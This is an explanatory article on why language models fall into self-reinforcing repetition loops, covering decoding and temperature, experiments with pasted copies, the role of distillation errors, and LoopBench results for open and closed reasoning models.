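# Self-reinforcing repetition loops in language models, and whether they are habits

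## How language models generate text, and what counts as a repetition loop

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. One of the oldest ways it fails is the repetition loop, in which the output keeps returning to the same sequence of words, or to the same few steps of reasoning, and makes no progress. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example. A model was given a few lines about the rim of a crater on the Moon. It added a sentence about the crater's age, wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands," and then kept repeating that sentence. Human writers almost never do this. In WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words, Xu and colleagues reported a back-to-back sentence repetition rate of 0.02 per cent.

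This kind of loop reinforces itself because each copy of the sentence makes another copy more probable. Human habits can be similar, and some psychologists hold that repetition alone can strengthen a habit, without any reward. The comparison matters in practice now that developers use language models as agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps and have a record of their own earlier actions in their input at every step.

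### One token at a time

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary of tens of thousands or more comes next. A decoding procedure then picks one token and adds it to the end of the text. Both steps repeat with the longer text until the procedure picks a special end token or the output reaches a length limit.

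The text that the model has before it at any moment is its context. The context holds the user's question and any documents that came with it, and it also holds every token the model has produced so far. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write the probability of a whole text as a product with one factor for each token:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

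The vertical bar means "given". Each factor depends on all the tokens to its left, and the formula makes no distinction between tokens a person typed and tokens the model generated. Chat systems mark whose turn it is, but those marks are also tokens. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed while it writes, so only the context changes between the first South Crater sentence and the tenth.

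### Greedy decoding, sampling and temperature

The simplest decoding procedure is greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest probability. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The model first gives each token i a raw score uᵢ, and the temperature t enters when the software turns these scores into probabilities:

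pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

Suppose the context ends with "located on the southern" and only four tokens have any real chance of coming next. With invented numbers, the probabilities might look like this:

| Next token | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| edge | always | 72% | 50% | 37% |
| rim | never | 18% | 25% | 26% |
| side | never | 7% | 15% | 20% |
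| slope | never | 3% | 10% | 17% |

Temperature 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which makes the most likely token even more likely. At 0.1, "edge" would be chosen 99.9 per cent of the time, so sampling would be almost the same as greedy decoding. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution.

Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before sampling. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9 and temperature at 1, it removes "slope" from the table and keeps the other three. If "edge" alone had a probability of 0.95, it would be the only candidate left, and the choice would no longer be random.

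### Training, reasoning models and agents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build these models. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, many of them from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts its weights so that it predicts them better. The result is a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and a model fine-tuned on requests and good replies is an instruction-tuned model. In reinforcement learning, outputs score well if people prefer them or if they pass a check, such as giving the right answer to a sum. Training then makes good outputs more probable and poor ones less probable. Only reinforcement learning uses anything like a reward for results. Pretraining makes the token that came next in the example more probable, whatever it was.

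A reasoning model has learned to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Some learn this through reinforcement learning, and many smaller ones through distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". An agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. It takes an action, the result enters its context, and it takes the next action.

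### When repeated text counts as a loop

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, give an exact definition. A sequence of tokens w₁, w₂, w₃, … repeats in cycles of length n if there is a position T such that

wₜ₊ₙ = wₜ for every t ≥ T.

The text before T can be anything. Starting one full cycle after T, each token is the same as the one n places earlier. In the crater example, where each word and each full stop is one token, T is the start of the first South Crater sentence and n is 14. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, describe the model's input in the same situation as some opening text, followed by some number of complete copies of a unit and the beginning of one more. The quantity to measure at each step is the probability of the token that continues the copy.

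Every output ends, so no experiment can check a condition on "every t". Researchers instead set thresholds, which vary a good deal. Holtzman and colleagues counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with a phrase of two or more tokens repeated at least three times. Mahaut and Franzon looked for cycles of more than one token that repeated at least twice. In their tests on Pythia, a family of small open models, 82 per cent of 16,000 sentence openings led to repetition by this standard under greedy decoding.

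Pipis, Garg and colleagues, in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), count a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times. They used a strict rule because they allowed reasoning models up to 30,000 tokens for a mathematics problem, and an answer that long can repeat itself without being stuck in a loop. A looser rule, ten tokens appearing ten times, flagged 49 per cent of greedy responses from the model QwQ-32B, compared with 4 per cent under the strict one. When they read the extra cases from the models they compared, nearly all were false alarms, such as an algebraic expression that the solution kept needing. Changing the strict rule to 40 tokens or to 30 occurrences moved the figures only slightly and did not change the models' ranking.

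The strict rule can miss loops in short outputs. A loop of 14 tokens has to run for 296 tokens before it qualifies (30 for the first occurrence and 14 for each of the other 19), but Xu and colleagues let their model write only 200 when they measured its repetition. Their crater loop would not have counted, although it is a clear case. A published looping rate therefore means little without the rule and output length used to measure it, and rates from different studies are rarely directly comparable.

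### Loops of meaning

All of these rules look for verbatim loops. A model can also repeat itself in varying words, which a search for identical tokens misses. Pipis and colleagues show this with two traces from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. One problem groups twelve letters into pairs and writes each pair in alphabetical order as a two-letter "word". The model counted the possible pairings correctly, then explained again and again, in slightly different sentences, that each word consists of its two letters in order. It broke off, restated the problem several times, and returned to the explanation, which this time turned into near-identical statements that never stopped.

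The other problem concerns eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. Here the model did move forward, but it made a mistake, ran into a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake. It repeated this cycle several times before making a different mistake.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, looked for such circling inside the model. For each sentence that a reasoning model wrote, they averaged the final-layer activations, which are the internal numbers from which the model computes the next token. They then sorted the sentences into 200 groups by the similarity of these averages. In a run that ended in a loop, the sentences began to cycle through the same groups while their wording still differed, and verbatim repetition came later. Duan and colleagues report that loops made of sentences regularly develop in this order, with meaning repeating before wording. They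 treat loops of digits, which are common in long calculations, as a separate kind. The results depend on the number of groups. With only a few, almost any long argument would seem to keep returning to the same place, so a loop of meaning can't be defined as sharply as a verbatim loop, which has an equation.

### Useful repetition

Much repetition is necessary. Xu and colleagues point out that names, set phrases and proverbs recur throughout long documents, and that a model should become more likely to produce them once they have appeared. Songs repeat their refrains, and code must spell a function's name the same way in every call. A developer who asks a model to change one line of a long file wants the rest copied exactly.

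Even perfectly periodic text can be correct. The decimal expansion of 1/7, 0.142857142857…, repeats the same six digits forever, and a user who asks for the same line a hundred times should get it a hundred times. Whether a repetition is degenerate depends on whether the task required it, so one cannot tell from the token sequence alone. A description of a loop therefore has to mention progress as well as repetition.

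The difficulty is greatest in structured output such as JSON, a data format in which every record repeats the same field names, colons and quotation marks, so a blanket ban on repeated tokens would do the most damage there. Chen and Wang found that loops are also more common in structured text than in prose. Under default settings, the small open model Qwen3-4B looped in 21 per cent of its outputs when prompted for structured text and in none when prompted for prose. For Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model, the figures were 16 and 7 per cent.

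### From GPT-2 to reasoning models

Researchers had noticed repetitive output before 2019, when Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to it. They used GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million weights, to write 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens. Under greedy decoding, 73.66 per cent of the passages ended in repetition, compared with 0.28 per cent of comparable human text. Beam search, which follows several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable, reduced this to 28.94 per cent. Plain sampling reduced it to 0.22 per cent, but the text often made little sense. With sampling limited to the 40 most likely tokens, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raised repetition from 0.78 to 8.86 per cent.

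The result puzzled people, since one would expect the most probable text to be the best. Holtzman and colleagues suggested that people avoid stating the obvious, so human text repeatedly departs from the most likely next word, and always choosing that word produces text unlike anything people write. They also doubted that larger models with the same training objective would solve the problem.

For a while, that forecast was too pessimistic. According to a short history by Pipis and colleagues, looping became less severe as models grew and developers improved instruction-tuning data. Data seems to have mattered a great deal. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) found a strong correlation between degenerate loops and the amount of repetition in the training text.

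The problem returned with reasoning models. DeepSeek advises users of its reasoning model R1 to keep the temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 to prevent "endless repetitions" or incoherent output. Pipis and colleagues suspect that loops arise from the chains of thought, which often backtrack and recheck earlier steps, creating many points where a loop can start. On a set of tasks that Duan and colleagues designed to provoke loops, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B never got stuck repeating sentences, while a reasoning model of the same family and size, distilled by DeepSeek, did so in 37 per cent of cases.

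Closed models loop less often. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, looped on roughly 5 to 7 per cent of the same tasks, almost always in strings of digits, and not at all on two standard sets of hard questions. Chen and Wang tested eleven open models with between 1.5 and 9 billion weights, and reported in October 2026 that such models can still repeat a line until they run out of tokens. They reported this both in chains of thought and in tool calls, the commands an agent uses to act.

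## How repetition raises the probability of more repetition

A program can repeat itself forever without any self-reinforcement. Suppose it chooses each word based only on the previous word. After "the", the most likely word is "edge", with a probability of 0.4. After "edge" it is "of", and after "of" it is "the". Under greedy decoding, the program writes "the edge of the edge of the edge of" until someone stops it, and the probability of "edge" after "the" stays at 0.4 however many times the phrase repeats.

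Mathematicians call such a program a first-order Markov model. In 2020, Fu and colleagues wrote the first theoretical analysis of repetition in generated text, which, as Xu and colleagues recount, assumed that language models behave approximately like this. But a language model computes each prediction from its whole context, so a different kind of loop is possible. In self-reinforcement, a sequence becomes more probable the more often it has already occurred in the context. Holtzman and colleagues plotted an example in 2019, in which each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable. They called this a "positive feedback loop" and found it for the vast majority of phrases they tried, long or short, including phrases made of random words.

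Both kinds of loop produce the same text, so telling them apart requires a test that holds the last few words fixed and varies only how many times the sentence has already appeared. Xu and colleagues use the sentence "I love oranges." The test compares the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". For the Markov program, the two probabilities must be equal because the last word is "love" both times. If a language model gives different probabilities, the difference comes from the earlier text.

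### One sentence, a hundred copies

Xu and colleagues ran this test on a large scale, using a 16-layer model with 750 million weights that they had trained on WikiText-103. They took a sentence, pasted up to 100 further copies after it, and recorded the probability that the model gave to every token in every copy. They pasted the copies themselves because the model did not always loop when it generated text, and its loops often contained stray tokens or small changes. Pasting also let them test sentences that the model would never have written.

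The experiment used 1,000 sentences from each of three sources: WikiText-103 articles outside the training set, the BookCorpus book collection, and strings of tokens picked at random from the vocabulary.

Write L for the number of tokens in the sentence, and p(n, l) for the probability of its l-th token when n complete copies come before the current one. The first time through, n is 0. Xu and colleagues computed three measures for each n and averaged them over the sentences from each source:

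TPₙ = (1/L) × Σₗ p(n, l)

IPₙ = (1/L) × Σₗ 1[p(n, l) > p(0, l)]

WRₙ = (1/L) × Σₗ 1[p(n, l) > p(0, l) and token l is the most probable of all tokens]

The expression 1[…] equals one if the condition in the brackets holds and zero if it doesn't. TP is therefore the average token probability. IP is the share of tokens that have become more probable than they were the first time, and WR, the "winner rate", is the share that have become more probable and are now also the model's first choice. With invented numbers, one earlier copy might change the orange sentence like this:

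| Token | No earlier copy | One earlier copy | First choice after one copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.02 | 0.10 | no |
| love | 0.10 | 0.60 | yes |
| oranges | 0.01 | 0.30 | yes |
| . | 0.30 | 0.25 | no |

TP rises from 0.11 to 0.31. Three of the four tokens have become more probable, so IP₁ is 75 per cent, and WR₁ is 50 per cent. Greedy decoding would not repeat this sentence yet, because it would choose a first token other than "I".

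In the real data, a single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90 per cent of tokens (IP₁) for all three sources. This figure can be misleading because it counts a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, although the smaller rise would not affect greedy decoding. The other two measures are more informative about loops. Both rose almost without interruption as Xu and colleagues added copies, then levelled off.

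Repetition also raised the probability of random strings. In one that began "fría backed rounds Manganiello", the probability of "rounds" rose with the number of copies much as the probability of "general" did in the ordinary sentence "She is named a proxy general under Gaara." Neither grammar nor facts about the world make "rounds" a good continuation there, so the only reason to predict it is that it followed the same words earlier.

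The probability of random strings rose more slowly than that of real sentences, however, and Xu and colleagues suspected that their lower starting probability was the reason. Because real and random text also differ in many other ways, the researchers divided the WikiText sentences into five equal groups by average token probability at first occurrence. The groups that started with higher probabilities reached higher TP and WR as the sentences were repeated.

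This result explains why greedy decoding is so prone to loops. It builds each sentence from the most probable tokens, so its sentences start with high probabilities, and these are the sentences whose probability grows fastest. Self-reinforcement then does two things. It lifts tokens that were not the first choice until they are, which starts the copying, and it goes on lifting them afterwards, which makes the copying harder to interrupt. (Xu and colleagues used the finding to design a training method, DITTO, that penalises repeated sentences.)

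### Loops that nobody pasted in

Tests with pasted text don't show whether the same thing happens when a model writes freely. Xu and colleagues checked the loop about the South Crater, which their model had produced by itself, and found that the probability of "located" rose almost steadily from one copy to the next. That result covers only one word in one loop, whereas Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023), in *Penalty Decoding*, measured this across a whole test set, using GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Whenever a token recurred in the output, they compared its probability with its probability at the previous occurrence, and did the same for runs of two, three and four tokens.

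Under greedy decoding, 44.12 per cent of all output tokens were repeats that had become more probable. The figure was 23.71 per cent with sampling from the five most likely tokens, and 17.62 per cent with top-p sampling at p = 0.95. The gap was much wider for runs of four tokens, where the figures were 37.82, 4.81 and 1.71 per cent respectively.

These numbers show that the rise occurs in ordinary output, but they do not measure its strength. Zhu and colleagues divided by the length of the whole output, so a text with few repeats scores low even if every repeat has become far more probable. Only the pasting method holds everything else fixed, so these numbers can't show whether sampling weakens the effect or just produces fewer repeats to count.

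### Larger models and single tokens

Xu and colleagues' model was small and was trained only on Wikipedia. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment on eleven models from two families, OPT and LLaMA, with 125 million to 65 billion weights. It again used 1,000 sentences from each of the three kinds of source, and after ten copies of a sentence the average probability had risen sharply in every model. In LLaMA-7B, the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1 as copies of "Answer is A" accumulated.

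Larger models also showed the effect. The probability of repeating a random string, which had risen only moderately in the earlier study, now approached one. Yan and colleagues think larger models and more training data may explain the difference, since the earlier model was trained on hundreds of millions of tokens and the newer ones on up to trillions.

They then tested how much of a sentence has to recur. They kept some tokens in place and replaced the others with random ones in each copy, producing sequences such as "Apple there is red", "Apple logo is red", "Apple juice is red". Even a single constant token became more probable with each copy. With two constant tokens, the probability rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several copies if the tokens were adjacent. If other tokens stood between them, it rose to about 0.2, and the distance made little difference. Four constant tokens produced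 a stronger effect than two, and larger models showed more reinforcement, especially between separated tokens.

Self-reinforcement works on any pair of tokens that keep occurring together, even without a verbatim loop. A repeated sentence is the extreme case, in which all the earlier tokens raise the probability of the next one.

The same process is at work in prompts that contain no loop. People often show a model a few solved examples before the real question, a technique known as in-context learning. Yan and colleagues gave LLaMA-65B five solved multiple-choice questions, with the options rearranged so that the correct answer was always D. The examples were still valid, but the repetition made the model favour D. Its accuracy on new questions whose answer was D was 77 per cent, compared with 60 per cent after a balanced set of examples. On questions with any other answer, accuracy fell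 from 64 to 58 per cent.

### Where the effect reverses

In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) put up to 30 copies of a noun in the context and found that the effect on the noun's probability depended on where it was measured. Directly after the block of copies, the probability climbed and levelled off by about 20 copies in all three models tested there. In a new sentence after the block, it rose at first and then usually fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, the noun's average probability in the new sentence was 22 per cent after three copies and 6.5 per cent after thirty.

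Wang reports this rise and fall in all 13 models tested, based on how far each word's probability at 30 copies is below its highest value at any number of copies, including 30. This measure cannot be negative, so a positive average is weak evidence. The average curves, which turned downwards before 30 copies in 12 of the 13 models, are better evidence.

In a control experiment, Wang replaced the block with 30 copies of the word "table", or with random filler of the same length. The probability of the original noun dropped below 0.1 per cent in all four models used for this check, so neither a longer context by itself nor repetition of something else produces the initial rise.

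For loops, the position directly after the block is the one that matters, because a looping model is always partway through a pattern and predicting its next token. Repetition mainly increases the tendency to continue that pattern. If the output does break into a new sentence, a word that has occurred thirty times may be less likely to return than one that has occurred three times. However, Wang tested single nouns, and whole sentences might behave differently.

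### Speech models and the word "purple"

Two studies from 2026 looked for related effects in systems that do more than continue written text. Full-duplex speech models listen and talk at the same time, generating a token for every short frame of audio even while silent. Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026), in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, played recordings of human conversations to two such models, Moshi and PersonaPlex, for up to an hour. Repetition set in during 65 per cent of Moshi's runs and 90 per cent of PersonaPlex's.

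In the PersonaPlex runs, the word that the model got stuck repeating had usually been growing more frequent before the loop began. Self-reinforcement could explain this, but so could a hidden cause that made the word steadily more likely. To distinguish the two, Kim and colleagues took 20 conversations for each model and stopped each one at least 30 seconds before repetition set in. They forced the model to say "purple", a word absent from the previous two minutes, between 0 and 32 times, and then let it speak freely for 20 seconds.

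Without forced insertions of the word "purple", neither model ever said it. In PersonaPlex, its share of the words spoken rose steeply up to four insertions and kept rising after that, reaching 28.4 per cent at 32. In Moshi, it stayed below 10 per cent. The insertions must have caused the increase, because the experimenters chose both the word and the number of insertions. The percentages may be higher than in typical speech, because all these conversations were heading towards repetition.

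Along with self-reinforcement, the models' limited memory contributed to the repetition. Both models hold only about four minutes of conversation in memory, and Kim and colleagues found that speech deteriorates after the first entry drops out. In Moshi, preserving this entry, with no other change, raised the share of runs free of repetition from 35 to 90 per cent.

### Feedback without a left-to-right text

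Continuous diffusion language models work on every position of a text together, rather than writing from left to right. They start with random numbers at each position, refine them over a series of steps, and turn them into tokens only at the end. Many of these models pass each step's estimate of the finished text to the next step as an extra input. Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied what this feedback does in a family of models called ELF, in *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

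When researchers raised the strength of the feedback from zero to its normal level and changed nothing else, repetition increased. A model trained without the feedback produced almost no repetition. The researchers then looked for a pattern in the numbers being fed back. They averaged the feedback within the most repetitive quarter of 4,096 generated texts, did the same for the least repetitive quarter, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a single direction in the model's space of internal numbers along which repetitive and normal texts differ.

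Subtracting a fixed amount of this direction from the feedback at every step reduced repetition in ELF-B, the smallest of the models. The average share of four-word sequences that had already appeared in the same text fell from 7.28 to 4.48 per cent, while a grammar score hardly changed. The share of texts that were more repetitive than almost all of the BBC news articles Zhang and colleagues used for comparison fell only from 90 to 74 per cent, so the direction accounts for only part of the problem.

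This process is related to self-reinforcement, since the model's provisional output returns as input and pushes the final text towards repetition. It does not meet the definition used here, because the feedback runs from one refinement step to the next, not from earlier words to later ones, and nobody varied how many times a phrase had already occurred.

### The odds of escape

Under greedy decoding, a loop ends only if another token becomes more probable than the one that continues it. Under sampling, the model can leave a loop by chance at any token, but this usually takes longer the more self-reinforcement has raised the probability of repeating.

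Take a loop of 10 tokens, and suppose that each token has the same probability q of continuing it. The chance of completing one more full cycle is q¹⁰, and the chance of completing at least k more is q¹⁰ multiplied by itself k times. Adding these chances for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the expected number of further full cycles:

E = q¹⁰ / (1 − q¹⁰)

| q | Chance of completing the next cycle | Expected further full cycles |
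|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | about 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | about 9.5 |
| 0.999 | 99% | about 99 |

If each token continues the loop with probability q, the chance of leaving at each step is 1 − q. Raising q by only about 0.1, from 0.9 to 0.999, cuts that chance from one in ten to one in a thousand, so the loop lasts about a hundred times as long on average. The exact level at which the probabilities plateau in Xu and colleagues' curves is therefore important. A model that levels off at 0.99 will usually leave a short loop within a few hundred tokens, while one that levels off at 0.999 may stay for a thousand or more.

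The formula assumes that q is constant, as it would be for the Markov program, but with self-reinforcement q rises as the loop continues. Suppose q is 0.9 during the first further cycle, 0.99 during the second and 0.999 from then on. About 65 per cent of runs still leave during the first cycle, so most runs would never look like loops. The minority that complete two cycles continue for about 99 more on average, which raises the average over all runs from 0.5 to about 32 further cycles.

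Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, distinguish the risk of entering a loop from the probability of staying in it at each step. Their formula for long repetitions counts the entry risk once but multiplies in the probability of staying for every step the loop has to last. In texts that had become repetitive, they also went back to the start of the first loop, replaced two tokens with likely alternatives and let the model continue. The share of repetitive texts fell from 26.6 to 10.8 per cent under greedy decoding and from 5.9 to 0.7 per cent under top-p sampling. A small change at the start was often enough to prevent repetition, but they did not try the same change later in the loop, so the experiment doesn't show how much harder escape becomes.

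Common sampling settings make escape less likely than the table suggests. Lee and colleagues point out that under top-p sampling, a model can leave a loop only through a token in the selected set. With p at 0.9, a loop token that has reached a probability of 0.9 is the only token in the set, so the expected number of further cycles at q = 0.9 rises from 0.5 to infinity unless the probabilities change. Lowering the temperature has a similar but milder effect. If the loop token has a probability of 0.9 and a single rival has the remaining 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 raises the loop token's probability to 0.988 and the expected number of further cycles from 0.5 to about 7.7.

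## What starts a loop

Self-reinforcement explains why a loop continues, but something else has to cause the first return to an earlier sentence. Once the copying is under way, common sampling settings may make it impossible to stop. Chen and Wang pasted up to 200 copies of a passage into the contexts of their eleven models. By the end, between 71 and 100 per cent of the passages, depending on the test, had no position where top-p sampling at 0.9 could break the repetition.

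### Students that loop more than their teachers

In 2025, Pipis and colleagues measured how often nine open reasoning models looped on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They collected 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures and applied their strict rule for counting loops. Every model looped at low temperatures, and looping decreased as the temperature rose. At temperature 0, the rates for eight of the models were:

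| Model | Responses that looped |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

QwQ-32B, the teacher of both OpenThinker3 models, looped in 4 per cent of responses. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop just as often. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent, so most of its loops must come from what Pipis and colleagues call errors in learning, which are differences between what the teacher's texts contained and what the student learned from them.

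The difficulty of a problem also affects how often models loop. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8, then compared its greedy responses on the 20 hardest and the 20 easiest. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 per cent of responses to the hard problems and 13 per cent of those to the easy ones. Most other models showed the same pattern, but the two Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, began to present it, and then repeated lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" without end. A loop can therefore also start after a model has found the answer, when it fails to stop.

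To see what the student lacked, Pipis and colleagues returned to the letter-pairing problem where OpenThinker3-1.5B had got stuck. They cut off its text just before the final loop and had the student and the teacher each continue it five times with greedy decoding. The student looped every time and the teacher never did. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7, and GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's and one of the student's contained a useful insight.

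Results were more mixed on the problem about numbers divisible by 22. The teacher found the mistake and solved the problem in all five greedy continuations when it started from the student's first contradiction. But when it started from a much later point, where the student had begun to repeat the same two sums, it got stuck too in all five. A context full of another model's errors can draw a stronger model into a loop that it probably would not have started itself.

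### An easy step next to a hard one

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways that errors in learning can produce loops. One involves a point in a solution where a useful step, such as the next line of a proof, is hard to identify, but an easy step, such as restating the problem, leads back to something already in the text.

Suppose the training texts contain n kinds of situation, all equally common. In situation i, the text takes the useful step aᵢ with probability 1 − p and the easy step a₀ with probability p. Each situation has its own useful step, but the student cannot tell the situations apart. It must use the same probabilities in all of them: q₀ for the easy step and q₁ to qₙ for the useful ones. Training adjusts these to minimise the average loss:

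loss = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) × Σᵢ log qᵢ

Since the probabilities must add up to one, the loss is lowest when each equals the overall frequency of that step in the training texts:

q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n

If p is 0.3 and n is 5, the student correctly gives the easy step a probability of 0.3 and spreads the remaining 0.7 over five useful steps, at 0.14 each. The useful steps together are more than twice as likely as the easy step, but greedy decoding picks the single most likely option, so it takes the easy step, returns to where it was, and takes it again. The loop appears once the student confuses at least three useful steps, since each then has a probability of 0.23 or less, whereas with only two, each would have 0.35 and the output would move forward.

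To test this on a real network, Pipis and colleagues trained a small one, with about 85 million weights, on an artificial puzzle. The model's input is a list of connections between numbered points. A starting point leads to a junction, which splits into five separate paths, each with its own end point. One end point is the goal. Each step of a training walk moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the junction has a hard choice, because every other point has a single way forward.

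Under greedy decoding, the trained model often went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.48 per cent of puzzles, although picking a path at random would succeed in 20 per cent. When the paths were shorter, the model learned to pick the right one and the loops almost disappeared.

The probability of jumping back stayed level or fell as a loop went on, so self-reinforcement did not cause these loops. The probability rose towards 1 only in a version where one in a thousand training walks was itself a loop. On this puzzle, the network therefore produced the same kind of loop as a Markov program, even though it could read its whole history.

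These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. Taehyun Kim pointed out an error in how the training code handled padding, the filler tokens that bring texts to equal length. Pipis and colleagues then retrained the affected models. Some details changed, including how far the model overestimated the probability of jumping back, but the main conclusions did not. The error did not affect the measurements of existing reasoning models.

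### Errors that persist

The other mechanism does not require a hard step. Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks so that each one picked any of the five paths at random, followed it to the end, and returned to the start if it had not found the goal. A perfect student would give each path a probability of 0.2, but a real student's probabilities are slightly off, and greedy decoding always takes the most likely path, even if its lead is tiny.

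These small errors tended to favour the same paths on each visit to the junction. If they had changed at random between visits, the model would have tried different paths and soon found the goal. Under greedy decoding, the model took its most-used path 11.84 times per puzzle on average and reached the goal in 44.43 per cent of puzzles. At the higher temperatures tested, it took its most-used path about twice per puzzle and reached the goal in roughly 99 per cent.

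Self-reinforcement could explain this, since the paths the model has already taken remain in the context. Pipis and colleagues therefore tracked the path ranked second at each visit, which greedy decoding does not take. From one visit to the next, the top-ranked path stayed the same in 80 per cent of cases and the second-ranked path in 60 per cent. With five paths, each figure would be only about 20 per cent if the rankings were unrelated. Reinforcement by past choices is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause. The test does not isolate it completely, because a path that ranks second now may have ranked first, and been taken, at an earlier visit.

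Changing the training walks removed the loops. In the changed walks, the probability of each path already tried drops by 0.1, and the untried paths share the difference. After one failed attempt, the tried path has a probability of 0.1 and the other four have 0.225 each. A model trained on these walks never took the same path twice under greedy decoding and solved every puzzle.

The two mechanisms can also combine. Pipis and colleagues built a puzzle with ten paths, in which the training walks chose the correct path with probability 0.5 and four of the wrong ones with probability 0.125 each. At first, the student cannot tell the paths apart. Once it has followed a wrong path, it can distinguish that path from the others, and the best estimate for it is its true probability of 0.125. The other nine share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each, so greedy decoding returns to the path that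 just failed. The trained model behaved much as this calculation predicts, taking its most-used path almost 17 times per puzzle. This resembles the divisibility problem, where the student kept returning to the same contradiction.

### The limits of temperature

A higher temperature reduces looping under both mechanisms, but it doesn't correct errors in the learned probabilities. How much those errors matter depends on their size. In the puzzle with equally likely paths, they were small, and at temperature 1 the model's walks were about as long as a perfect student's (29.6 steps versus 29.9).

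On the hard-junction puzzle, by contrast, a model trained on walks that sometimes explored wrong paths needed 67.4 steps on average at temperature 1, compared with 24.6 for a perfect student. It reached the goal in 72 per cent of puzzles, while a perfect student would almost always have reached it. Real models show a similar gap. The OpenThinker3 students rarely loop at high temperatures, but their answers are still longer than their teacher's. Pipis and colleagues conclude that raising the temperature is a stopgap when the errors are large.

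It is uncertain how closely the puzzles match real reasoning. Every possible step in a puzzle is known and can be counted, but nobody can list all the ways a proof might continue.

### LoopBench

In January 2026, Duan and colleagues published LoopBench, a set of problems on which they tested open and closed models. It has 100 problems in each of seven categories. Three categories involve long calculations: square roots, long division and Newton's method, which approaches an answer by repeated correction. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, truth-teller puzzles, path planning and logical paradoxes.

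Duan and colleagues separately count numerical loops, in which digits repeat for more than 500 tokens, and statement loops, in which sentences repeat. The table shows some of their results. They ran the open models at temperature 0.6 with a mild penalty on repeated tokens, and the closed models with their default settings.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
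| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 27.8% | 13.4% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 24.3% | 5.8% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13.7% | 8.7% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-base | 20.6% | 1.7% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 11.0% | 1.3% | 12.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

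Numerical loops occur in base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models alike, while statement loops occur mostly in reasoning models. Statement loops also decrease more sharply at higher temperatures. When Duan and colleagues raised the temperature of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 0.1 to 1 and let it choose among more tokens, its statement loops fell from 61.4 to 3.9 per cent and its numerical loops from 30.6 to 14.9 per cent.

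Overall, Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. This may be partly because the total combines two opposite trends. Between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, statement loops become rarer and numerical loops become more common.

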